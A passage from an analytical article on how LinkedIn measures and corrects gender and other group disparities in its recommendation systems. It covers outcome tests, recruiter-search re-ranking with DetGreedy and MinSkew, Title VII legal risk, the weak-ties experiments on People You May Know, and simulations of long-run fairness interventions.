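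LinkedIn now runs a version of this test for race, using the privacy-preserving estimates instead of labels. Osoba and colleagues weight each pair of neighbours by their probabilities of group membership. If the higher-ranked candidate has an 80% chance of being Black, Hispanic or Native American and the lower-ranked one has a 30% chance, the pair counts as 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of a case where a member of those groups ranks above a non-member, and as 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 of the reverse. They merged the groups because six categories make 15 combinations, and there weren't enough pairs for each.

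Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the races of neighbours in the ranking are independent. This is doubtful when the ranking model puts similar people together, and Osoba and colleagues list it as an open problem. They checked the calculation on 40,000 synthetic lists, and the encrypted version matched the correct values to within 0.0003. But they generated the race probabilities independently of the outcomes, so the check confirms the arithmetic and does not show how well the test would detect a real racial gap. The test that compares people with equal scores has been worked out for race, but LinkedIn had not deployed that version by June 2026.

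### Repeat users and people whom nobody saw

Some people account for far more events in a log than others. Suppose 100 women each appear once and 20 of them get a good outcome. Another woman appears 100 times and gets a good outcome 90 times. Women's success rate is 55% across all events, but the average of their individual success rates is 21%.

DiCiccio and colleagues showed by simulation that a few people with many records can reverse an audit's result. They generated 50,000 records for each of two groups, with group 1 doing slightly worse than group 2 at the same score. Then they added ten people to group 1, each with 1,000 records and unusually good outcomes. When they treated every record as independent, group 1 appeared to do better at most scores. Their own test, which gives each person equal weight, still showed the original pattern. Ordinary significance tests have the same flaw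 because they count 1,000 records from one person as 1,000 independent observations.

The log also doesn't show how members would have responded to alerts they never got. A company that finds women under-scored at the threshold might want to lower the threshold for women, but without those responses it can only guess how far. DiCiccio and colleagues suggest lowering it temporarily to find out, or correcting it in steps and testing again after each. A company that uses only the log can instead raise the threshold for the other group, which requires no guess but takes alerts away from people in that group.

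The outcome test can't detect when the system keeps qualified people from being shown at all. If it scores a thousand well-qualified women so low that they never appear on anyone's screen, they produce no outcomes, and a comparison of the people who did appear may show no disparity.

### When the outcome itself is biased

The strongest reason to doubt the outcome test is that the outcomes on a professional network are other people's choices. Suppose recruiters respond to 30% of strong male applicants but only 20% of equally strong women, and to 45% of outstanding men but only 30% of outstanding women. Each gender has 100 strong and 20 outstanding members, all of whom will apply if they get an alert. The score exactly matches the probability that a recruiter will respond, and everyone with a score of at least 0.3 gets an alert.

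| | Alerts to men | Alerts to women | Responses to men | Responses to women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by predicted response | 120 | 20 | 39 | 6 |
| Ranked by ability | 70 | 70 | 24 | 16 |

The first row passes the outcome test because recruiters respond to 30% of both the men and the women at the threshold. But the women there are outstanding while the men are strong, and 100 strong women got no alert although they were as able as the 100 strong men who did.

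In the second row, the same 140 alerts go to all the outstanding members and to 50 strong members of each gender. This allocation fails the test because strong men and strong women now have equal scores, but the men get more responses. An auditor would report that the algorithm under-scores men and would correct it by moving alerts from women to men, which raises total responses from 40 to 45. Yu and Saint-Jacques found the same pattern in InstaJob. The model may simply have underestimated how much men would achieve, recruiters may have preferred men, men may have been more ready to apply, or some of each may be true. The published analysis doesn't separate these causes.

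Yu and Saint-Jacques judge an algorithm only by the outcome its builders chose, so they treat recruiters' prejudice and women's reluctance to apply as human bias, which needs a different remedy from a model's prediction errors. Sending more alerts to women would not make a recruiter less prejudiced. They think it would be better to tell a hesitant applicant that she is in the top 10% of applicants, or to show recruiters education and experience more prominently than names and photographs. Prediction errors call for correcting the scores, and new page designs would not fix them.

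The distinction helps an engineer decide what to repair, but it is less convincing as a way of assigning responsibility. In the example, recruiters' prejudice alone leaves women with 16 of 40 responses, or 40%. Once the algorithm has learned to predict that prejudice and sends alerts accordingly, women get 6 of 45, or 13%. The recruiters have not changed, so the further loss comes from the algorithm and from LinkedIn's choice of what it should predict.

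The numbers are deliberately extreme. Real scores depend on many other things, and a model without gender as an input would learn such a prejudice only through features that differ between men and women. It is unknown how much of this prejudice LinkedIn's models learned.

### LinkedIn's policy since 2023

LinkedIn has made the outcome test its standard. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) describe a framework in which engineers are responsible for "equal AI treatment" and product teams pursue "product equity", which means better results for groups that face barriers. They argue that engineers usually know too little about a product's social context to trade one against the other.

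Equal treatment has two definitions, depending on the feature. If a feature hands out scarce opportunities, such as places in People You May Know or recruiter search, its scores for the people it ranks must satisfy predictive parity. If it serves the person looking at the screen, as job recommendations do, it must give every group a minimum quality of service, measured for example by how well the ranking matches what users go on to choose. The second definition is a much weaker safeguard for job seekers. If women tend to click on lower-paid jobs, the system may learn to show them those jobs, and it can still pass because its predictions may be as good for women as for men.

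The researchers applied the framework to People Also Viewed, which suggests further profiles to someone reading a member's profile and is the second-largest source of profile views on LinkedIn. Women did better than men with the same score, with a gap of 13.3% on the researchers' measure. The researchers first looked for a remedy that did not use gender.

| Change to the model | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
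| None | 13.3% |
| More information about members | 13.1% |
| Best selection of features without gender | 10.7% |
| Gender as an input | 2.8% |
| Separate score correction for men and women | 0% |

Adding information made the model more accurate (AUC rose from 65.1% to 66.8%) but hardly changed the gap. So a more accurate model does not necessarily treat groups more evenly, even when its predictions are the source of the gap. The separate correction for men and women replaces each score with the average outcome that people of that gender with that score actually had. LinkedIn's policy allows this use of gender only after the alternatives have failed and if the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

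In a live comparison, the corrected version narrowed the gap and raised the number of actions on suggested profiles by 2%. Showing more women could have exposed them to more unwanted contact, so the researchers checked how women responded. The share of connection requests that women accepted rose from 20.3% to 23.4%. The share of messages they answered fell slightly, from 31.3% to 30.6%, and reports of unwanted requests stayed near 46 per million. These comparisons are rough because the same woman could benefit from the correction on one viewer's screen and not on another's, which makes the two versions harder to compare. The researchers describe the analysis as a reasonable heuristic.

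The researchers refuse to correct scores using deliberately falsified group labels, because it would mean knowingly giving some members a wrong score. The same objection applies to race probabilities based on surname and ZIP code. By its own reasoning, LinkedIn can therefore use such estimates to measure a racial gap but not to close it.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge the framework's main weakness, which is that predictive parity can preserve the status quo and even harm under-represented groups. They call accepting this "a *conscious choice*" and justify it by arguing that equal treatment at least keeps the algorithm from compounding society's bias. The recruiter example contradicts this argument, because an algorithm that satisfied predictive parity cut women's share of responses from 40% to 13%.

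The researchers also recognise that members whose group rarely used the site may get very low scores however qualified they are. They propose setting aside a small share of sessions, such as 5%, to show people who may be good candidates but about whom the model has too little data. Viewers' responses to those suggestions would then become training data. In their hypothetical example, an AI researcher whose suggestions were 75% men and 25% women might eventually see 65% men and 35% women, with predictive parity still in force. They report no trial of the idea.

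They classify such exploration as product equity, along with messages that warn recruiters when women are under-represented in a search and a setting that hides candidates' names and photographs. LinkedIn's re-ranking of recruiter search is also product equity, because it deliberately uses gender to reorder candidates, regardless of what their scores predict.

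## LinkedIn's re-ranking of recruiter search

In 2018 LinkedIn began re-ranking recruiter search results so that men and women appear near the top in the same proportions as among all candidates who match the search. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) described the method and a live test of it in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. Apart from a LinkedIn blog post in October 2018, their paper was the first published account of a professional network changing its candidate ranking for fairness. All three worked at LinkedIn, which chose the measures and held the data. LinkedIn has not published later changes to the system, so what recruiters use today may differ.

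### Fit and willingness to answer

Recruiter search aims at mutual interest, so its score combines estimates of whether the candidate is qualified for the search and whether she is willing to respond, according to Behzad and colleagues.

Estimates of how well a candidate fits a search and how interested they are in a new job can conflict. KDnuggets' *How LinkedIn Uses Machine Learning in its Recruiter Recommendation Systems* (2020) reports that searches for dentists once returned software engineers because the models favoured people looking for jobs.

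LinkedIn has to guess willingness from members' behaviour and circumstances. It offers recruiters a filter for "active talent", meaning members who are more likely to respond. According to LinkedIn's description in Deloitte's *Independent Accountant's Report* (2024), the filter's signals include whether a member recently updated her profile, whether she shares résumé data with recruiters, and whether her employer has had layoffs. None of these refers to gender, but layoffs at a mostly male company would make more men look available. If the ranking score uses similar signals, it can favour one gender in the same way.

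### Skew@k and MinSkew@k

Skew@k compares a group's share of the first $k$ places with its target share, the share that the company wants it to have:

$$\text{Skew}_a@k = \ln\left(\frac{p_a^{(k)}}{p_a}\right)$$

Here $p_a^{(k)}$ is the share of group $a$ in the top $k$, and $p_a$ is its target share. In the example of the ten accountants, women made up half of the pool and held one of the top four places, so their Skew@4 was ln(0.25/0.5) = −0.69. For men it was ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.41. Because of the logarithm, a group with twice its target share and a group with half its target share get values of the same size with opposite signs.

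MinSkew@k gives one number per list by taking the value for the worst-off group:

$$\text{MinSkew}@k = \min_a \text{Skew}_a@k$$

For the accountants, MinSkew@4 is −0.69. MinSkew is zero when every group has its target share and negative otherwise, because a surplus for one group means a shortfall for another. It doesn't show which group fell short. A search for nurses with too few men and a search for engineers with too few women can have the same MinSkew, and an average over many searches combines the two cases.

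Even a perfect ranker can't always reach zero, because it has to place whole people. If the pool is 42% women, the target for the first 25 places is 10.5 women. The two nearest possibilities are:

| Women in the top 25 | Women's skew | Men's skew | MinSkew@25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.049 | 0.034 | −0.049 |
| 11 | 0.047 | −0.035 | −0.035 |

The best possible value at 25 places is therefore about −0.035. At 100 places the ranker can include exactly 42 women, so the best value is 0. An auditor who finds −0.035 at 25 places may be looking at a list that cannot score any higher.

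Chance also lowers MinSkew. Random lists of 100 people from a large pool that is 42% women will sometimes have too few women and sometimes too few men. These shortfalls partly cancel when women's skew is averaged across lists, but MinSkew is negative whenever either gender falls short. It therefore averages about −0.09 even though the selection favours neither gender.

### How DetGreedy builds the list

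LinkedIn's algorithm is called DetGreedy, short for "deterministic greedy". It aims to keep each group's count close to its target at every place in the list, so that a recruiter who stops after 10 candidates and one who stops after 80 both see a representative mix. If $c_a(k)$ is the number of people from group $a$ in the first $k$ places, the requirement is

$$\lfloor p_a k \rfloor \le c_a(k) \le \lceil p_a k \rceil$$

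The brackets mean rounding down on the left and up on the right. The algorithm sorts each group by score and then fills the list from the top. For each place $k$ it does the following:

1. It checks whether any group has fewer people in the list than its minimum for place $k$. If so, it takes the next person from that group. If several groups are short, it takes the one whose next person has the highest score.
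2. If no group is short, it looks at the groups that are still below their maximum and takes the next person with the highest score.

With the ten accountants, the target is 50% for each gender, and the first six places come out like this:

| Place | Minimum and maximum per gender | Person placed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | Man, 0.6 | Tie with a woman |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | Woman, 0.6 | Women are short |
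| 3 | 1 and 2 | Man, 0.6 | Next woman has 0.4 |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | Woman, 0.4 | Women are short |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | Man, 0.6 | Next woman has 0.4 |
| 6 | 3 and 3 | Woman, 0.4 | Women are short |

The third man with a score of 0.6 drops to fifth place, behind a woman with 0.4. Within each gender, people are still ranked by score. Behzad and colleagues write that the method never compares people from different groups, but the published algorithm does compare them whenever no group is short, as it did here for places 1, 3 and 5.

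If women are half the pool and the best remaining man always outscores the best remaining woman, men take all of those free places, which are the odd-numbered ones. Men are then first in every search, two of the top three, and 13 of the top 25, and every list still meets the requirement. The smaller a group's share of the pool, the further down the list its first guaranteed place is. The rule guarantees a woman by fifth place when women are 20% of the pool, but only by 25th, the last place on the first page of results, when they are 4%.

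Geyik and colleagues prove that DetGreedy always meets the minimums when there are up to three groups and enough candidates in each. With four groups, it can miss one. Suppose two groups have targets of 40% and two have targets of 10%, and the two highest-scoring candidates, one from each small group, take the first two places. By the third place, each large group should have at least one candidate, but there is room for only one of them. This would matter if LinkedIn balanced gender and age together, since three gender categories and three age bands make nine groups.

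The researchers also designed DetConstSort, an algorithm that can rearrange people it has already placed, and proved that it meets the minimums for any number of groups. In simulations with two to ten groups, DetGreedy stayed closest to the original score order. LinkedIn chose it because of this and because it was simple to build. The researchers drew every group's scores from the same distribution, so the simulations provide little evidence of how much balancing disrupts the score order when one group tends to score lower.

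LinkedIn's researchers preferred to re-rank the finished list rather than repair the model because re-ranking works with any model. Other rules also already alter the list after scoring, such as one that removes people who work at the recruiter's own company. The researchers found re-ranking easier than removing bias from the training data, where other information can stand in for gender. They call it a "fail-safe" that can work alongside repairs to the model or its data.

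The 2018 system re-ranked candidates twice. A quick model scored the matching members, and DetGreedy balanced the list before it was cut. A second model then re-scored the remaining members, and DetGreedy balanced the list again. If LinkedIn had balanced only the final list, the first cut could have left too few women to fill the places meant for them.

### The live test in 2018

LinkedIn tested the system for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A random half saw the re-ranked lists and the rest saw candidates in score order.

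| Measure | Score order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with a representative list | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew@100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent by recruiters | | Change within 1%, not significant |
| Messages with a positive reply | | Change within 1%, not significant |

Behzad and colleagues, who later compared these figures with their own outside measurements, convert the averages into shares. In a typical search, the worse-off gender had about 77% of its expected share of the top 100 before re-ranking and about 99% afterwards. If women were the worse-off gender and made up 42% of the pool, their number in the top 100 would rise from about 32 to nearly 42.

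Converting skew to a share depends on which logarithm LinkedIn used. Geyik and colleagues define skew with the natural logarithm, but in their worked example, where men have half their target share, they give the skew as about −0.3. That is the base-10 value, and the natural logarithm would give −0.69. If the test results were also in base 10, the worse-off gender had about 55% of its expected share before the change and 97% or 98% afterwards. The example may contain a slip, and the natural logarithm is the safer assumption because it appears in the definition. Still, the size of the original gap is less certain than a result reported to three decimal places would normally be.

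Part of the improvement comes from DetGreedy removing chance imbalances along with systematic ones. If random lists average about −0.09, perhaps a third of the −0.259 would have appeared even if the scores had favoured neither gender, though the exact amount depends on the pools.

The 33% of searches that were representative before re-ranking is even harder to interpret, because a list counts as representative only if it meets the minimums at every place. If half the pool is women, a random order would do so throughout the first ten places only about 3% of the time. So the other 67% of searches were not necessarily biased, and many of the 33% probably had short lists or pools made up almost entirely of one gender. The 5% of searches that still failed after re-ranking may have run out of candidates of one gender.

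The test was large enough to give fairly strong evidence that re-ranking did not harm LinkedIn's business. Recruiters sent about as many messages as before and got about as many positive replies, even though the system had moved some people above others with higher scores. LinkedIn then gave the re-ranked lists to all recruiters worldwide.

The published results don't include how many messages women received or how many women were hired. The algorithm is designed to produce a representative list, so the first two rows of the table mainly confirm that the software worked. It matters more to the women whether recruiters contacted more of the women they now saw. The total number of messages could have stayed the same even if recruiters had skipped past them to the next man.

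### Which pool sets the target

The algorithm can re-rank results towards any target. Geyik and colleagues say the target could come from a legal mandate, a voluntary commitment or the make-up of a baseline population. LinkedIn used the gender mix of the members who matched the recruiter's search.

The researchers matched the gender mix of the top results to that of everyone who fits the search, and they justified this by treating all of those people as qualified. If women are 42% of the qualified people and 42% of the top results, a qualified woman is as likely to reach the top as a qualified man, which is the idea behind a fairness criterion called equal opportunity. Using the gender mix of all members would ignore how that mix varies by occupation. The researchers also liked the rule because it was easy to explain. A recruiter who learns the gender mix of sales associates in Anchorage,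 Alaska, will find the same mix in the top results.

But matching a search is a poor measure of being qualified. Suppose 500 men and 500 women in New York could do an accounting job, and the recruiter asks for people who list budgeting as a skill. If 300 of the men and 200 of the women list it, the pool of matching candidates is 40% women. DetGreedy puts 10 women in the first 25 places, and MinSkew@25 is zero. Measured against the 1,000 people who could do the job, women's skew is ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. The 300 women who left budgeting off their profiles never appear, however LinkedIn orders the rest. The numbers are invented, but the gap fits Jersin's account of how men and women list their skills.

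LinkedIn also infers skills that members haven't listed, and the description Deloitte examined includes members' connections among the clues. Someone with many connections who know legal research is more likely to be credited with that skill. This could help women who undersell themselves, but it could also widen the gender gap if the people who have a skill are mostly men and men mostly connect with each other.

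People who match a search by mistake also distort the target. If a search for dentists retrieves 100 dentists, half of them women, and 100 software engineers, of whom 20 are women, the pool is 35% women. Balancing to that target would give women too few places among the dentists. Recruiters can also shift the target by applying filters, such as keeping only "active talent". If more men than women show signs of being active, and LinkedIn computes the target after applying the filter, the target will include the difference in behaviour that re-ranking was meant to offset.

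The target also depends on group labels. The 2018 system counted inferred gender, so a woman mislabeled as a man competed for the men's places. In a pool with few women, she could rank much lower than she would have with the right label. The test did not cover race, and a list can have the right number of women but no Black women near the top.

Even with perfect labels and retrieval, matching the gender mix of the candidate pool may not be enough. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues discuss a search that returns 80 men and 20 women for a job where gender is irrelevant. They argue that a fair result may need more than 20% women if women faced barriers to getting the qualifications or if the recruiter's requirements are needlessly narrow. LinkedIn's re-ranking would only keep each page at 20% women.

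### The legal risk in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers and employment agencies from treating people differently because of their sex. It also restricts neutral-looking criteria that screen out one sex disproportionately without a good business reason. Ranking people by willingness to respond may violate this restriction if men respond more, but reordering them by gender to fix the problem may itself count as treating people differently because of their sex.

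The man who dropped from third place to fifth among the accountants dropped because he is a man. His legal claim is stronger if he falls from 25th to 26th, onto a page the recruiter never opens. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic ones. The Court held that the city needed strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for discrimination. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that members of a majority group don't face a higher burden of proof than anyone else. A 1991 amendment to Title VII also bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests by sex, though a relevance score on a website may not count as such a test.

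LinkedIn could reasonably reply that its ranking doesn't hire anyone and that recruiters are free to scroll down. It could add that, apart from rounding, neither gender gets a larger share of the top results than its share of the people who matched the search. Title VII was written for employers and employment agencies, and it isn't clear that a search tool is either. Behzad and colleagues, writing in 2025, illustrate this uncertainty with *Mobley v. Workday*, a then-ongoing lawsuit against a maker of hiring software.

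The dispute is largely about whether fairness in hiring is owed to groups or to individuals. The replies about proportions answer a complaint about groups, while *Ricci* suggests that a court would also ask why a particular man was moved down the list. The risk therefore seems real to me only in that a court could take it seriously, since the harm from losing a few places is hard to prove.

LinkedIn's later statements are cautious. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there are no clear legal or policy processes for correcting models with demographic data. Their framework keeps affirmative action out of models and leaves it to product teams, partly because models change and are sometimes not maintained, and because an adjustment buried in a model may remain after the law changes.

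That division makes it easier to see who approved the adjustment and to switch it off, but the man in fifth place would be ranked there whichever team wrote the code.

### Prompts that change the search

In August 2022 LinkedIn announced Diversity Nudges, which aim to change the pool of candidates in a search rather than their ranking. *Corporate America is still too male* (Thier, 2022) describes a notification that shows the recruiter the ratio of men to women when a search is unbalanced and suggests skills, locations or companies to add. LinkedIn's announcement, *Improve Gender Representation in Your Candidate Pools with These Diversity Features*, presents the prompts as an addition to the "representative results" that the company had always tried to provide.

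In a demonstration reported in HR Brew's *Everything you need to know about LinkedIn's new DEI recruiting tool* (2022), 20% of the results of a search for a software engineer were women. Adding a location that the tool suggested raised the figure to 35%. If LinkedIn balances the new list as it did in 2018, the target number of women in the first 25 places would rise from 5 to 8.75, so the recruiter would see eight or nine women on the first page.

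One demonstration doesn't show what usually happens. If 40% of the engineers in the added location were women, that location would need three times as many engineers as the original one to bring the combined share of women to 35%. Many searches won't have a location like that to add, and many jobs can't be done from another location.

The prompts look legally safer than re-ranking. The recruiter adds a city or a skill, which applies equally to men and women, and nobody moves down the list because of gender. The suggestion itself depends on gender, though, since the tool picks criteria that will bring in more women. Recruiters can also dismiss the suggestion.

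Behzad and colleagues saw no Diversity Nudges in the searches they ran between December 2024 and May 2025. They used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version with fewer functions, so LinkedIn may have withdrawn the feature or kept it only for full subscribers.

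## Live experiments on connection suggestions

Members whom recruiters never find may still hear about jobs from people they know. In *A Responsible Approach to Creating Global Economic Opportunities With AI*, Xu (2021), who headed data science at LinkedIn, credited the site's connection suggestions, called People You May Know, with 40% of all connections made there. Xu also said that applicants were four times more likely to get a job at a company where they had connections. The hiring figure doesn't prove that connections lead to jobs, because people also tend to know others at companies that suit them. An experiment can test this by randomly assigning which suggestions members get.

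### Weak ties and job moves

*A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties* (Rajkumar et al., 2022) analysed experiments that LinkedIn had run on People You May Know between 2015 and 2019. LinkedIn randomly assigned members to versions of the algorithm that differed in their data sources and in the weight they gave to invitations, acceptances and later contact. The number of mutual connections was one of the most important inputs, so some versions suggested more close contacts and others more distant ones. The 2015 experiment covered more than 4 million members, nearly all in the United States. The 2019 experiments covered more than 16 million worldwide, who made about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs.

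The sociologist Mark Granovetter had argued in 1973 that acquaintances, or weak ties, are better sources of job news than close friends, who mostly know the same people. To test this, the researchers measured the strength of a tie between members $i$ and $j$ as

$$\frac{M_{ij}}{D_i + D_j - M_{ij} - 2}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the number of connections they share and $D_i$ and $D_j$ are the numbers each has. Two people with 200 and 300 connections, ten of them shared, get 10/488, or about 0.02. The researchers also counted the messages the two exchanged. They recorded a job move through a tie if one person joined a company where the other had started at least a year earlier, and the two had been connected for at least a year. Nobody knows whether the first person actually helped.

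Active job seekers make more connections anyway, so the researchers used only the differences created by random assignment. Suppose one version leads members to form 0.2 more weak ties each than the standard version, and two more of every 10,000 members then make such a job move. Dividing 0.0002 by 0.2 gives one job move per thousand weak ties. The calculation is valid only if the versions affected jobs solely through new connections, which is plausible because the experiments left job recommendations and job search unchanged.

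The experiments reversed the pattern in simple correlations, which had linked stronger ties to more job moves. New contacts were more likely to lead to a job move the more mutual connections they shared with the member, up to about ten, after which the chance fell. Contacts with whom members exchanged few messages also led to more moves than those with whom they exchanged many, but this result is less certain because members choose how much to write after connecting.

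An audit that only counts connections could therefore miss a disparity. If men and women each gain ten connections a month, but the men typically have ten mutual connections with each new contact and the women have thirty, the men's new contacts will probably lead to more jobs. Rajkumar and his co-authors found that weak ties produced more applications in industries that rely heavily on software, but they reported no breakdown by gender or race.

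The experiments also caused a dispute about consent. LinkedIn did not tell users that the tests were under way, according to *LinkedIn ran social experiments on over 20 million users for 5 years* (2022), a New York Times story reprinted by Business Standard. Infopackets' *LinkedIn Defends Testing On Users* reported the company's reply that its user agreement covered the tests. The Hastings Center's *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent* rejected that kind of defence because none of the members knew they were in an experiment. MIT's ethics board had approved the study.

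Rajkumar defended the experiments in a story carried by NZ Herald, saying "No one was put at a disadvantage to find a job." His results make that hard to accept in hindsight, because if moderately weak ties lead to more jobs, members whose version suggested fewer such ties had slightly worse prospects. Michael Zimmer, who directs a data ethics centre at Marquette University, made a similar point, according to UPI (2022). Nobody knew beforehand which version was better, which counts in LinkedIn's favour, but doctors who run drug trials ask for consent despite the same uncertainty.

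### Measuring inequality without group labels

LinkedIn tests nearly every change to its site on a random group of members. Companies usually compare the average result with that of a control group, which can hide a change that helps some people and hurts others. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, therefore added the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality:

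$$A_\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the quantity measured for member $i$, such as invitations or job applications, and $\varepsilon$ expresses how much the person using the index dislikes inequality. The index is zero when everybody has the same amount.

In a hypothetical group of ten members, each gets one invitation a day. One new version of a feature raises this to two for everybody. Another gives two members nine invitations a day and the other eight one every four days. Both versions average two a day, but with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the index is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Multiplying the average by one minus the index gives the equal amount per member that the decision-maker would consider just as good. For the second version this is one invitation a day, the same as before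 the change, so she would see no improvement despite the doubled average.

To find a manager's $\varepsilon$, the researchers ask how many sessions she would give up to have them spread more equally among members. She imagines a site with a million weekly sessions, 95% of them by the more active half of its members, and names the lowest total she would accept if that half's share fell to 70%. A manager with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ would accept a total as low as about 749,000.

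The formula appeals to LinkedIn mainly because it contains no group labels. In *LinkedIn tries to improve equality across its site* (Kahn, 2020), Saint-Jacques said that the company lacked data on many protected traits, including ethnicity and religion. He and his colleagues expect the index to reveal most changes that widen a gap between two groups of members, including groups that nobody thought to monitor.

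The index can miss harm to protected groups. Suppose that, among five men and five women, three men and two women get three invitations each and everyone else gets one. A new algorithm then gives three invitations to every man and one to every woman. The index stays the same because five people still get three invitations and five still get one, but the women's average falls from 1.8 to 1. The index is useful for finding changes that need a closer look, but it can't replace a comparison of men and women.

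In one reported result, the instant job alerts whose scores Yu and Saint-Jacques later audited made engagement more equal. Engagement rose by 6.72% among members with weak networks and by 2.66% among those with strong ones, but LinkedIn multiplied these figures by a random number to keep the real ones secret. If it used the same number for both, the first group gained about 2.5 times as much as the second. Saint-Jacques and colleagues think this happened because poorly connected members rarely hear about vacancies from friends, and because early notice reaches people before a long list of applicants discourages them. The scores behind the alerts could still be too low for men, because a feature can narrow the gap between active and inactive members while misjudging one gender.

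Every month, LinkedIn reviews the experiments with the largest effects on inequality. Saint-Jacques told Kahn that product managers must consider these effects but do not have to choose the more equal version.

### Frequent and infrequent members

LinkedIn's internal audit of People You May Know concerned differences between frequent and less frequent users. According to VentureBeat, frequent users supplied most of the training data, so the model increasingly favoured them. Some received far more invitations than they could answer. LinkedIn gave influencers, senior executives and recruiters at big companies as examples in a statement quoted by Social Media Today.

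LinkedIn first lowered the scores of people who already had many unanswered invitations. Members then sent 1% fewer invitations, but the people who received invitations visited the site 1% more. The company says its changes halved the number of members who received too many invitations in a week.

It also tested two ways of re-ranking the suggestions, which *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2020) describes. The first aims for equality of opportunity, which here means that scores should have the same distribution among frequent and infrequent members who attract invitations. The algorithm replaces each candidate's score with its percentile among invited members of the same group. If 0.3 is higher than 80% of the scores of invited infrequent members, and 0.5 is higher than 80% of those of invited frequent members, both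 become 0.8 and rank equally. Members shown higher in the list are more likely to be invited, so the method gives more weight to invitations to members shown lower. If third place halves the chance of an invitation, each invitation to a member shown there counts double.

The second method, equalized odds, also requires the same spread of scores among people who got no invitation. It achieves this partly by moving scores at random, which may explain its smaller gains in live tests:

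| Change for infrequent members | Equality of opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent to them | +5.72% | +2.77% |
| Invitations accepted | +4.85% | +2.26% |

Frequent members saw no statistically significant change under either method, but they may still have lost some invitations. If they receive ten times as many invitations in total, the 5.72% gain could have come entirely from them while reducing their total by only 0.57%, which is easy to miss.

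Members in such a test also affect one another. The same infrequent member may be suggested both to viewers with the new ranking and to viewers with the old one. Suppose she accepts five invitations a week, however many she gets. If viewers with the new ranking invite her more often, she will accept more of their invitations and fewer of the others', and the new ranking will look better although she has made no more connections. The test can also understate the new ranking's effect if her new contacts bring her back to the site and she starts inviting people in the comparison group. Rajkumar and his co-authors reduced the problem by counting only connections that a member had started through a suggestion. They also checked that the versions did not change how much members posted or how many requests they received. Nandy and colleagues do not describe how they handled the problem.

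LinkedIn later tried again. Acharya, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing for Member Value in an Edge Building Marketplace*, report that promoting inactive members at random had given inconsistent results, and that adding a score for how likely they were to return had not made them return more. They give the formula that ranks the suggestions, without the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$\text{score} = p\,[1 + q(\alpha + \beta v)]$$

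Here $p$ is the chance that the viewer sends an invitation, $q$ the chance that the candidate accepts, and $v$ the value of the connection. The new method adds $p\lambda$ to the scores of inactive members. Each has her own $\lambda$, which grows as she falls further below a minimum number of expected invitations. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. An inactive candidate with $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.5$ scores 0.15 and ranks below an active one with $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, who scores 0.26. A $\lambda$ of 1.2 raises the inactive candidate's score to 0.27, which moves her above the active one. LinkedIn does this only for inactive members who seem likely to respond.

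Acharya and colleagues call this the first successful attempt to promote inactive members, which is odd given the gains reported in 2020. LinkedIn may have started to judge success by whether those members kept coming back.

Inactivity is not a protected trait, and helping inactive members may do little for a protected group. Suppose frequent members receive 800 of every 1,000 invitations and infrequent members receive 200, and that women receive 40% of the invitations to frequent members and 50% of those to infrequent members. Raising invitations to infrequent members by 5.72% would raise women's share of all invitations from 42.0% to 42.1%. If women were instead more common among frequent members, the same increase would lower their share.

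LinkedIn told VentureBeat that it planned to look at age, race and gender next. Xu reported in 2021 that men and women were equally likely to appear as suggestions, but women were more likely to be invited and less likely to accept. She found similar outcomes for men and women with equal scores. Yu and Saint-Jacques did not, but they probably tested another version. Xu did not report the size of the differences in invitations and acceptances, or any results by race or age.

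### Why a fair list can leave a growing gap

Live tests last only weeks, while networks grow over years. Nil-Jana Akpinar of Carnegie Mellon University and three of the LinkedIn researchers behind the 2020 re-ranking simulated the longer run in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*. They chose simulation partly because members affect one another, which makes live tests hard to interpret, and partly because a long experiment could harm people.

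Their network has 1,000 members, 65% in a majority group and 35% in a minority. Majority members start with about 34 connections on average and minority members with about 26. At each of 2,500 steps, some members see a list of 20 suggestions, and those with larger networks see lists more often. The chance of a connection depends on the size of the viewer's network, the number of mutual connections and how similar the two people are. The score does not use group membership.

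With no intervention, majority members' networks went from 30% larger than minority members' to 60% larger. The majority got 75.5% of the exposure. Exposure counts places in the suggestion lists, weighted by how much attention each place attracts. Akpinar and colleagues then tried two remedies.

Under the first intervention, every list had to give the two groups exposure in proportion to their size. The majority's share of exposure fell to 66.3%, close to the 65% target. The difference in average network size still grew, but more slowly, and by the end minority members had only 2.1 more connections on average than with no intervention. Proportional exposure does not produce equal numbers of connections when viewers are more likely to connect with people from the majority.

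The second remedy equalised the expected number of connections that each group's members would gain by appearing in a list. The majority then made up 65.4% of the people who gained a connection this way, almost exactly its target. But every connection also adds one to the viewer's network, and the majority received 68.7% of the total when both sides were counted. The majority must therefore have made up about 72% of the viewers who made connections. Majority members looked at suggestions more often and connected with more of the people they saw. Per person, they gained about 18% more connections than minority members, a gap that an audit of any single day's lists would miss.

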